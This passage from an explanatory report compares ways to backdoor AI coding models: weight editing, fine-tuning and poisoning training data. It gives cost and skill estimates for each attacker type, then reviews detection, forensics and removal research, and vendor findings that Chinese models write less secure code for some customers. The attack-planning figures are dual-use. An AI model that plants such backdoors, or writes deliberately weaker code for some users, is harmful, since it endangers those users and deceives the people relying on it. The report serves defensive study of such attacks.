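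People still built the set-up and decided what counted as success, but Dabholkar and colleagues have published their materials, so the next user needs less skill. A user who wanted a different payload would still need a way to score it. Checking whether a model answered "safe" is easy, but writing a program that recognises a subtle security flaw in any codebase is much harder.

AI models have also made the data cheaper to write. Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write their poisoned documents. At one minute per document, a person would need more than 8,300 hours to write 500,000, which would cost $830,000 at $100 an hour. A model would do it for an assumed $1,500. Without that saving, most individuals could not afford poisoning on this scale.

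The routes now differ more in the skill needed to judge the result than in the skill needed to carry them out. A fine-tune is the easiest to judge because the attacker can test it the same day and try again. An attacker who poisons pretraining data from outside the model's developer may never be able to test whether the poison reached a given model.

### Re-uploaders

For someone altering a released model of up to about 30 billion weights, fine-tuning is the cheapest route and needs the least skill. Retraining one layer, as Shankar did, is the second cheapest. It uses about as little computing and fewer handwritten examples, but the software is less familiar and the attacker has less evidence that it will work. Having an agent edit the weights is the third cheapest, and may already need the second-least skill for anyone who can reuse a working set-up. Calculating an edit by hand needs the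 most skill of these routes. Someone re-uploading a released model can't poison its original pretraining.

The difference between $1.50 and $30 is too small to affect an attacker's choice between weight editing and fine-tuning. The stronger reason to expect attackers to use fine-tuning is that it has worked on several coding models, with measured success rates.

If an experiment showed that an agent could edit a coding model for $35 so that it wrote insecure code, weight editing would probably move to first place on skill, because an attacker would need neither training data nor experience of training. Dabholkar and colleagues describe an early sign of this in a text model. Penha used Google's Gemini to edit a model with 0.8 billion weights so that it gave a chosen reply to an ordinary question about the weather. A fixed reply is much simpler than a flaw that fits the surrounding program.

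Edits might also become cheaper than fine-tuning for very large models. Running a model takes much less memory than training it, so an edit that needs only a few thousand runs could avoid much of a bill like Jane Street's. But the largest model in Dabholkar and colleagues' experiments had 4.3 billion weights, and an agent might take far longer and cost far more in fees to understand one with 671 billion.

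### The original publisher

Fine-tuning is still the cheapest and easiest route for the publisher, which has access to all three. The publisher can add poisoned examples to post-training it already planned to do, so even a very large model needs almost no extra computing. If the backdoor fails, the publisher repeats post-training, which is usually much cheaper than pretraining. Weight editing ranks second on cost, and pretraining poisoning third, because it needs far more text and a failure is so expensive to correct.

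Fine-tuning also needs the least skill, but weight editing and pretraining poisoning are hard to rank. Adding documents to a corpus is simple for staff who already manage it. Predicting whether the backdoor will survive mid-training and post-training takes expertise that may not exist yet, because researchers have tested survival only on small models. Editing weights is harder than adding documents, but it is much easier to check whether the resulting backdoor works.

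A publisher might still choose pretraining poisoning, despite the added expense and delay, if the resulting backdoors were harder for users to remove. The existing experiments can't show whether they are, because they differed in their payloads and kinds of clean training.

There is also less evidence about publishers than about outsiders. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier research mostly assumed the adversary was attacking the model builder, not that the builder was the adversary. As a result, nobody has measured how many employees would have to know about a backdoor. One person can fine-tune a model, but in a company, colleagues may review the data, run the tests and ask why a result changed. If a backdoor needed ten accomplices in post-training and only one in data collection, a publisher might prefer to poison the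 pretraining data despite the cost. The number of accomplices probably depends more on how a company divides its work than on the route.

### Outside poisoners

An outsider can't edit or fine-tune the developer's model, so they have to plant poisoned data for it to train on. If they can get examples into the fine-tuning data, that is the cheapest route, because about a hundred can be enough. Mada mentions a 2025 study that backdoored a code model with about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000, but doesn't name the study or say what the model had to do, so the figure may not apply to a model that writes whole programs.

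Gaining access to fine-tuning data is the difficult part. Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but add that researchers have studied this less than poisoning the web. An outsider who can't infiltrate a contractor can poison only the public web and public code. Posting text in public needs the least skill, since it requires no knowledge of a particular developer's suppliers or data formats.

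The cost of this last route depends on whether a useful backdoor needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the corpus, which isn't yet known. Based on estimates from Olmo 3's filters, an attacker might need about 6,300 web comments if the number is fixed, or 12.6 million if the share is. If a few hundred documents could teach a large model to run a command, poisoning the web would be almost as cheap as a fine-tune. With 2,500 documents, Hu and colleagues' largest model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. But that model had only 4 billion weights, and the success rate rose with model size.

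The outsider could also download a released model, fine-tune it for less than $100 and publish the altered copy. Poisoning the pretraining data makes sense mainly for someone who needs to reach people using the official version. Based on cost and skill alone, backdoors in altered copies are probably more common than outsiders' poison in official releases. The difference could still be small, because an attacker has to persuade people to choose an altered copy, while the official release already has users.

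## What evidence each route leaves

The cheapest attack is to fine-tune a released model and upload the result. Outsiders can look for evidence of this by comparing the upload with the genuine model. If the original publisher built in the backdoor before release, there may be no clean public version to compare with. Most of the evidence is then in training data, saved models, logs and employees' memories, so what an examiner can find depends on their access as well as the attacker's method.

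### Comparing a suspect model with a clean copy

An examiner who has an official copy of the model can first compare file hashes. If they all match, the weights are identical. If they don't, the examiner can subtract one set of weights from the other, and the pattern of the difference often indicates how somebody changed the model. BadSeek, for example, should differ from Alibaba's original only in its first layer. The edits that AI agents made to image-screening models changed at most 0.023% of the weights.

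A merged LoRA adapter usually changes many layers, but the change to each matrix has a recognisably low rank. With a rank-8 adapter, for example, every row of the change to a matrix is a combination of the same eight rows. Full fine-tuning normally produces a change of much higher rank. Rounding blurs the pattern slightly when the merged weights are saved, but the eight main directions should still stand out.

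None of these patterns establishes a motive, since a company that uses an adapter to teach a model its house style produces the same kind of difference as Mada's backdoor. The examiner also needs the right reference model, since an older version or a compressed copy would differ from the suspect model almost everywhere.

The method helps much less when the original publisher is the suspect. Even if the publisher released its base model, as the Qwen Team did, the difference between the two models includes every change made in post-training. If the pretraining data was poisoned, the base model is affected too, and subtracting it would remove part of the evidence. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) proposes a way to clean a model without a reference, because earlier methods typically assume that the defender has one or already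 knows the trigger.

### Searching a training dataset for poison

An auditor with access to the publisher's files can look for the poisoned examples directly. Large datasets take too long to read, so researchers have tried statistical methods. Le and colleagues tested how well one of them, a method from image recognition called spectral signatures, finds poisoned examples in datasets for coding models.

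The auditor trains a model on the suspect data and records R(x), the list of numbers by which the model represents each example x. They subtract the average, R̄, and find the direction v along which the examples differ most. Each example then gets a score:

score = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

Suppose each list has two numbers. Four ordinary requests to the bakery's model have the representations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a poisoned one has (10, 0). The average is (2, 0). Once the auditor subtracts it, the examples differ most in their first number, so v is (1, 0). The ordinary requests score 1, 9, 4 and 4, and the poisoned one scores 64. The auditor deletes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model on the rest.

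Le and colleagues tried 28 settings of this method against nine attacks. Without cleaning, every attack succeeded 100% of the time. The table gives the attack success rate after cleaning, first with the settings earlier researchers used and then with the best of the 28.

| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same piece of code each time | 0%, 0% | 98%, 28% | 100%, 42% |
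| Code varied at random | 0%, 0% | 100%, 4% | 100%, 99% |
| Code adapted to each program | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 39%, 14% |

The method did worse when more of the data was poisoned. Le and colleagues deleted 10% or 15% of the data, which leaves less room for wrong deletions as the share of poisoned examples rises. At the 15% rate, removing all the poison requires only one in 15 deletions to be correct if 1% of the examples are poisoned, but two in three if 10% are.

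The second figure in each pair is also optimistic, because Le and colleagues picked the best settings after seeing the results. They found that the right settings depend on the poison rate, which an auditor wouldn't know.

The method was less effective on Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a newer model, with 1% of the data poisoned. Even with improved settings, the attacks succeeded 12.5% of the time with the adapted trigger, 50% with the varied one and 100% with the fixed one. With the fixed trigger, 99.92% of the remaining examples were clean. In a dataset of 200,000, the other 0.08% would be about 165 poisoned examples, more than enough for several of the fine-tuned backdoors described earlier. An auditor who removes most of the poisoned examples may therefore leave the backdoor working.

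These tests covered poisoned fine-tuning data for models that describe code in English, not a pretraining corpus or models that write code. A calculated weight edit may involve no training dataset.

### Saved models, logs and staff

A publisher normally saves checkpoints during training, and an auditor who knows the trigger can use them to find when a backdoor appeared. The largest model in the 250-document experiment trained on an estimated 124,000 batches. If the publisher had saved a checkpoint every 1,000 batches, the auditor could test the middle one of the 124, discard the half that couldn't contain the change, and repeat. About seven tests would narrow the search from 124,000 batches of data to 1,000.

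However, an auditor who looks only for the sharpest rise in a backdoor's strength can blame the wrong training stage. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with command-line agents, the strongest backdoor came from pretraining data but gained most of its strength during clean fine-tuning. The auditor could check this by repeating the fine-tuning from a checkpoint saved before the suspect documents entered training, which would cost little for a model of that size.

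Training logs are especially useful for detecting a weight edit made inside the publisher, because the logged data and settings wouldn't account for a change somebody made by hand between checkpoints. Repeated runs rarely match exactly, since chips can add numbers in a different order. But if an auditor reran the last stretch of training and found a large discrepancy in one layer, they would have good reason to ask who had access to the files.

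Records can also help trace poisoned data to a person or supplier. Lists of data sources may show which contractor provided a poisoned fine-tuning example. For pretraining poison, the publisher may have kept the web address of each document, and public archives such as Common Crawl may have a copy of the page. Someone outside the company can sometimes check this kind of evidence if they know what text to look for.

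Interviews are most useful if the publisher planted the backdoor deliberately, because somebody there knows about it. If an outsider poisoned the data, the staff may know nothing, and their honest denials would sound the same as a lying colleague's. If the attacker re-uploaded an altered model, the records are on their computer and in their accounts with a model hub and perhaps a GPU rental company, and an investigator would need legal powers to get them.

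All of this assumes that the material still exists. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that an examiner shouldn't count on having the training data, partly because the examiner often works for a different organisation.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner for someone who has the model's files and nothing else. It needs no clean copy and no knowledge of the trigger or payload. Microsoft describes three signals behind it:

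- **A change in attention and output.** When a trigger is present, its tokens attend to one another and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them, which forms two separate triangles on a plot of the model's attention. The output also becomes more predictable.
- **Leaked training examples.** Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, a backdoored model often reproduces the examples used to poison it.
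- **Tolerance of inexact triggers.** In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Entropy is a standard measure of predictability. If a model is equally likely to choose any of four words, the entropy is 2 bits. If a trigger raises the probability of one word to 97% and leaves 1% for each of the others, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits.

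The scanner samples 510 outputs from the model and looks for strings that recur in them. It then adds each candidate string x to a few ordinary prompts and calculates

L(x) = γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div

L_attn is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, and L_ent is mainly the entropy of the output. L_div is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the parts. A real trigger should have a low total, so the scanner keeps the ten lowest candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

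Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 whose payload was a fixed phrase. In the five it missed, the trigger either didn't emerge from the leaked text or didn't reach the final ten. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But by the calculation used for Mada's false triggers, 13 clean results are compatible with a false positive rate of up to 21%, which would be far too high for scanning a whole model hub.

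The scanner also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code, the result most relevant to coding models. The sample is small, with three training runs of each of two models. A scanner that caught only 42% of such models would detect at least five of six 5% of the time.

One of those five detections is also questionable. The scanner flags a candidate trigger if it at least doubles the share of insecure programs. Here it flagged a fragment of code that looked nothing like the real trigger. A clean model might also write riskier programs after some fragments of code. The 13 clean results come from the test for fixed phrases, so they don't rule this out.

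All the backdoors in the study came from supervised fine-tuning, including LoRA, so the results apply most directly to a re-uploader's fine-tune with a fixed trigger. They don't show whether the scanner would detect a weight edit or pretraining poison. The second signal relies on the model having memorised poisoned examples, and nobody has tested how well it works when those examples were a few hundred documents among trillions of tokens.

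Triggers that depend on context, like Mada's, are another gap. Even when Haselhorst and colleagues used a clean copy of their model to rank its outputs, a meaningless string of digits ranked above the only relevant output. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes an attempt to work backwards from the bad behaviour to a meaningful trigger, such as a particular year. The attempt succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

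### The LessWrong audit

Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into a few hundred copies of six models, which had between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. The payloads they describe in most detail made the model comply with harmful requests or express a particular sentiment. Their examiner had the weights and knew the payload, but not the trigger. This was more information than Microsoft gave its examiner, and finding the trigger was still difficult.

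One test added thousands of candidate words to harmful requests, one at a time, and recorded which ones made the model comply. The planted trigger usually ranked high, though in Qwen3-4B it ranked near the middle. Many other words worked too, because the fine-tuning had made the models easier to manipulate in general.

Two automated searches did worse, assembling strings that got past the model's refusals but never recovering the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues then measured how sharply each word changed the model's reliance on the weights responsible for refusing. Combining this with a measure of refusal itself recovered the trigger 42% of the time. But a method designed around refusals may not transfer to a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code.

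Hughes and colleagues say it was easy to tell that something about these models was odd. The models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, differed from that of a clean fine-tune by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points. Their accuracy on three other benchmarks differed little. The oddity would be harder to notice outside the laboratory, where an examiner with a single suspect model has no clean fine-tune to compare it with.

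They also argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what it is meant to do. Any model has countless harmless triggers, such as a request to answer in Spanish, and an examiner needs some way to tell a malicious one from the rest. Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors without being told the payload, which seems to contradict this, but its last step uses one score for repetitive answers and another for insecure code, so it does rely on assumptions about what a payload looks like. For a coding model, insecure code is an obvious payload to look for, so the disagreement matters less than it would for a general chatbot.

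This audit, like Microsoft's, covered only supervised fine-tuning. Hughes and colleagues regard their backdoors as cruder than those a serious attacker would use, so the 42% could be too optimistic. Agents and statistical detectors have caught many calculated edits by inspecting weights alone, but those tests used different models, and no study has tested one detector on all three routes.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

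An owner who can't find the trigger may still be able to remove the backdoor, though many removal methods don't help in that case. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for example, doesn't need the original model but assumes that the defender knows the trigger.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for removing an unknown backdoor. The defender fine-tunes a second backdoor into the model, with a trigger they choose, and then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

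Huang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-8B, in agents that used tools for banking, office work and everyday tasks. The backdoors made the agent take actions such as deleting a file or transferring money. Their triggers were properties of the situation, such as a place, a language or formal writing, so they were more like Mada's trigger than a secret string. Before treatment, the backdoors worked almost every time.

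Across 115 experiments, adding the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. Some of the rest survived in whole or part, while in others the attacker's trigger now produced the defender's payload. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) warns that some other removal methods have a similar effect, weakening the original attack but leaving a trigger that still affects the model. An examiner who tested only for the original payload would wrongly conclude that the model was clean.

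Huang and colleagues report that the next step, training the model to ignore the defender's trigger, erased almost all the surviving backdoors. In their detailed results, the original backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. That is a good result for a defender who knows nothing about the attack, but one failure in eight is too many for an agent with access to a bank account. One of the two versions of the training also lowered the agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

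Backdoors were harder to remove when an attacker had put more than one in a model. In models with two to four, adding the defender's backdoor erased only 36% of the attacker's backdoors. The second step then cleared 19 of 21. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) studies the same side effect in models with eight backdoors by removing one at a time and measuring the effect on the others.

Trying to repair a model also affects the evidence. Huang and colleagues still found traces of the trigger in the middle layers of one model that no longer misbehaved. *LLM Forensics* (2026) likewise distinguishes recognising a trigger from acting on it. Some parts of the model identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the behaviour. Such traces might help show that a cleaned model once had a backdoor. However, Huang and colleagues knew what to look for. Further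 training could also erase the evidence an examiner needs, so an owner should keep an untouched copy of the model before starting repairs.

These experiments covered only fine-tuned backdoors. Fine-tuning on clean data often fails to remove a backdoor. Huang and colleagues' method does better because it deliberately disturbs the model's links between triggers and actions, but it isn't known whether the method would also disturb links created by weight editing or pretraining poisoning.

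### Chinese models and the code they write for different customers

The researchers discussed so far knew the backdoors existed because they had made them. Three companies have looked for conditional behaviour in models they didn't train, and all three found that Chinese models wrote less secure code for some customers than for others. Their results show how difficult it is to identify a backdoor from behaviour alone.

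CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no trigger words. According to the security news site The Hacker News (2025), this rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 sets of trigger words and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 tests.

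That is 250 programs for each set of trigger words, so the Tibet prompt would have produced 68 vulnerable programs, about 20 more than expected from the baseline. If the results are independent and the baseline also had 250 programs, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about 1.4% of comparisons, or one or two out of 121. This rough calculation probably understates the evidence, because every set used the same 50 tasks. CrowdStrike also reports a consistent pattern across sensitive subjects, which is more persuasive than the Tibet figure alone.

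Consulting firm Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compared four Chinese models with one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt said the code was for a US government agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, Kimi K2.5's didn't change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* lists 3,389 test runs, but the firm scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities and attributes the gap to refusals. The scored runs average about seven or eight programs for each combination of model and trigger phrase, although the firm repeated important tests up to 15 times. The refusals could also bias the comparison if a model declines more tasks for one customer than for another, because the remaining programs would no longer be a fair match.

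The 130% figure comes from comparing a prompt that names a US agency with one that names nobody, so it doesn't show whether the effect is specific to American customers or would appear with any government customer. Some of Booz Allen's longer prompts differ even more, with the neutral one describing only a senior software engineer and the American one adding classified systems, personnel records and several security standards.

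In *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, Luria (2026) reports that the security company Hirundo asked Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, one of the models Mada backdoored, to build the same web service for different customers, then attacked the results. Services built for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those built for a Chinese one. When the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group, the flaw that exposed all users' private data to anyone with a login was 28% more common.

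Hirundo built 190 services for each of these customers, and the strength of the evidence depends on what share of them were hackable. If half of the Chinese contractor's services were hackable, a 19% increase would mean 113 instead of 95, and chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. If 70% were hackable, the same increase would mean 158 instead of 133, and chance would produce that gap less than 1% of the time.

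All three companies have something to gain. CrowdStrike sells security products. Booz Allen is a US government contractor that promotes its own testing platform in the report and recommends banning Chinese models from government work and critical infrastructure. Hirundo offers a service it calls Westernization, which retrains models to remove their alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and Luria says the retraining closed all the gaps in Qwen3-Coder. These interests are a reason to want independent replication, though they don't make the measurements wrong.

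DeepSeek's results could also be unintentional. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and Lawfare connects the results with emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in a narrow area makes it worse in others. A model trained to respond negatively to Tibetan independence might write worse code for a Tibetan customer without anyone planning it. CrowdStrike noted that other models may have biases with their own trigger words.

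*WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that ordinary rephrasing of a prompt can also change how secure the code is, by an amount that varies between models. Telling a model to act as a security researcher didn't reliably make its code more secure. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote code for users with different personal descriptions. A security checker flagged between 34 and 71 problems per description, compared with 48 when the prompt had no description, but the paper found no systematic pattern in security.

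Booz Allen says it has no proof of intent and that the models didn't put backdoors in the code. Luria goes further and treats the earlier findings as early evidence of backdoors. Hirundo ran the model itself, which rules out a remote server that altered the answers. But the answers could still come from the prompt or from side effects of training. The success of Westernization doesn't identify the cause either. Huang and colleagues erased more than half of their backdoors by training the model on something unrelated, so a gap that closes after retraining could have had many causes.

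The small size of DeepSeek-R1's shift is another reason for caution. Mada's models went from 0% to 100% when the trigger appeared, while DeepSeek-R1 went from 19% to 27.2%. An accidental bias would likely produce a small shift, though a deliberate one could too.

Even proof of intent wouldn't identify the route, because the same behaviour could come from pretraining data, post-training or a weight edit. If the publisher has also released the base model, outsiders can test both models to see whether the behaviour was there before post-training. To learn more, an auditor would need the publisher's data, checkpoints and instructions to staff. A user deciding whether to deploy the model doesn't need to know any of this, because insecure code is equally dangerous whether or not anyone intended it.

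### Evidence by route and access

In the table, "reference" means the closest earlier or official version the examiner can get. The last column lists the kinds of detection or removal test researchers have tried on each route, though not always on coding models.

| Route and actor | With the model's files only | With a reference as well | With data, records and staff | Tests that covered the route |
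|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight edit, re-uploader | Sometimes unusual weights; sometimes odd behaviour, as when BadSeek reveals its hidden instructions | Exact location of the change | Edit programs and account records, if investigators can reach the attacker | Weight inspection, for calculated edits |
| Fine-tune, re-uploader | Often leaked examples, if the trigger is a fixed string | Changes across many layers, of low rank if the attacker used an adapter | Training examples, rental bills and account records, if investigators can reach the attacker | Microsoft's scanner, the LessWrong audit, removal |
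| Weight edit, original publisher | As for a re-uploader's edit | Little, unless the publisher released or saved the version before the edit | Weights that the logged training can't explain; access logs; staff who know | Weight inspection, for calculated edits |
| Fine-tune, original publisher | As for a re-uploader's fine-tune | The whole of post-training, with the backdoor somewhere in it | Poisoned examples, checkpoints from before and after, staff who know | The scanner, the audit, removal, spectral signatures |
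| Poisoned fine-tuning data, outside poisoner | As for a re-uploader's fine-tune | The whole of post-training | Poisoned examples and perhaps their supplier; staff may know nothing | The scanner, the audit, removal, spectral signatures |
| Pretraining poison, original publisher | Unknown | Little, because the base model contains the poison too | Poisoned documents, source lists, checkpoints, staff who know | None of these |
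| Pretraining poison, outside poisoner | Unknown, though planted text may survive on the web or in public archives | Little, because the base model contains the poison too | Poisoned documents and perhaps their web addresses; staff may know nothing | None of these |
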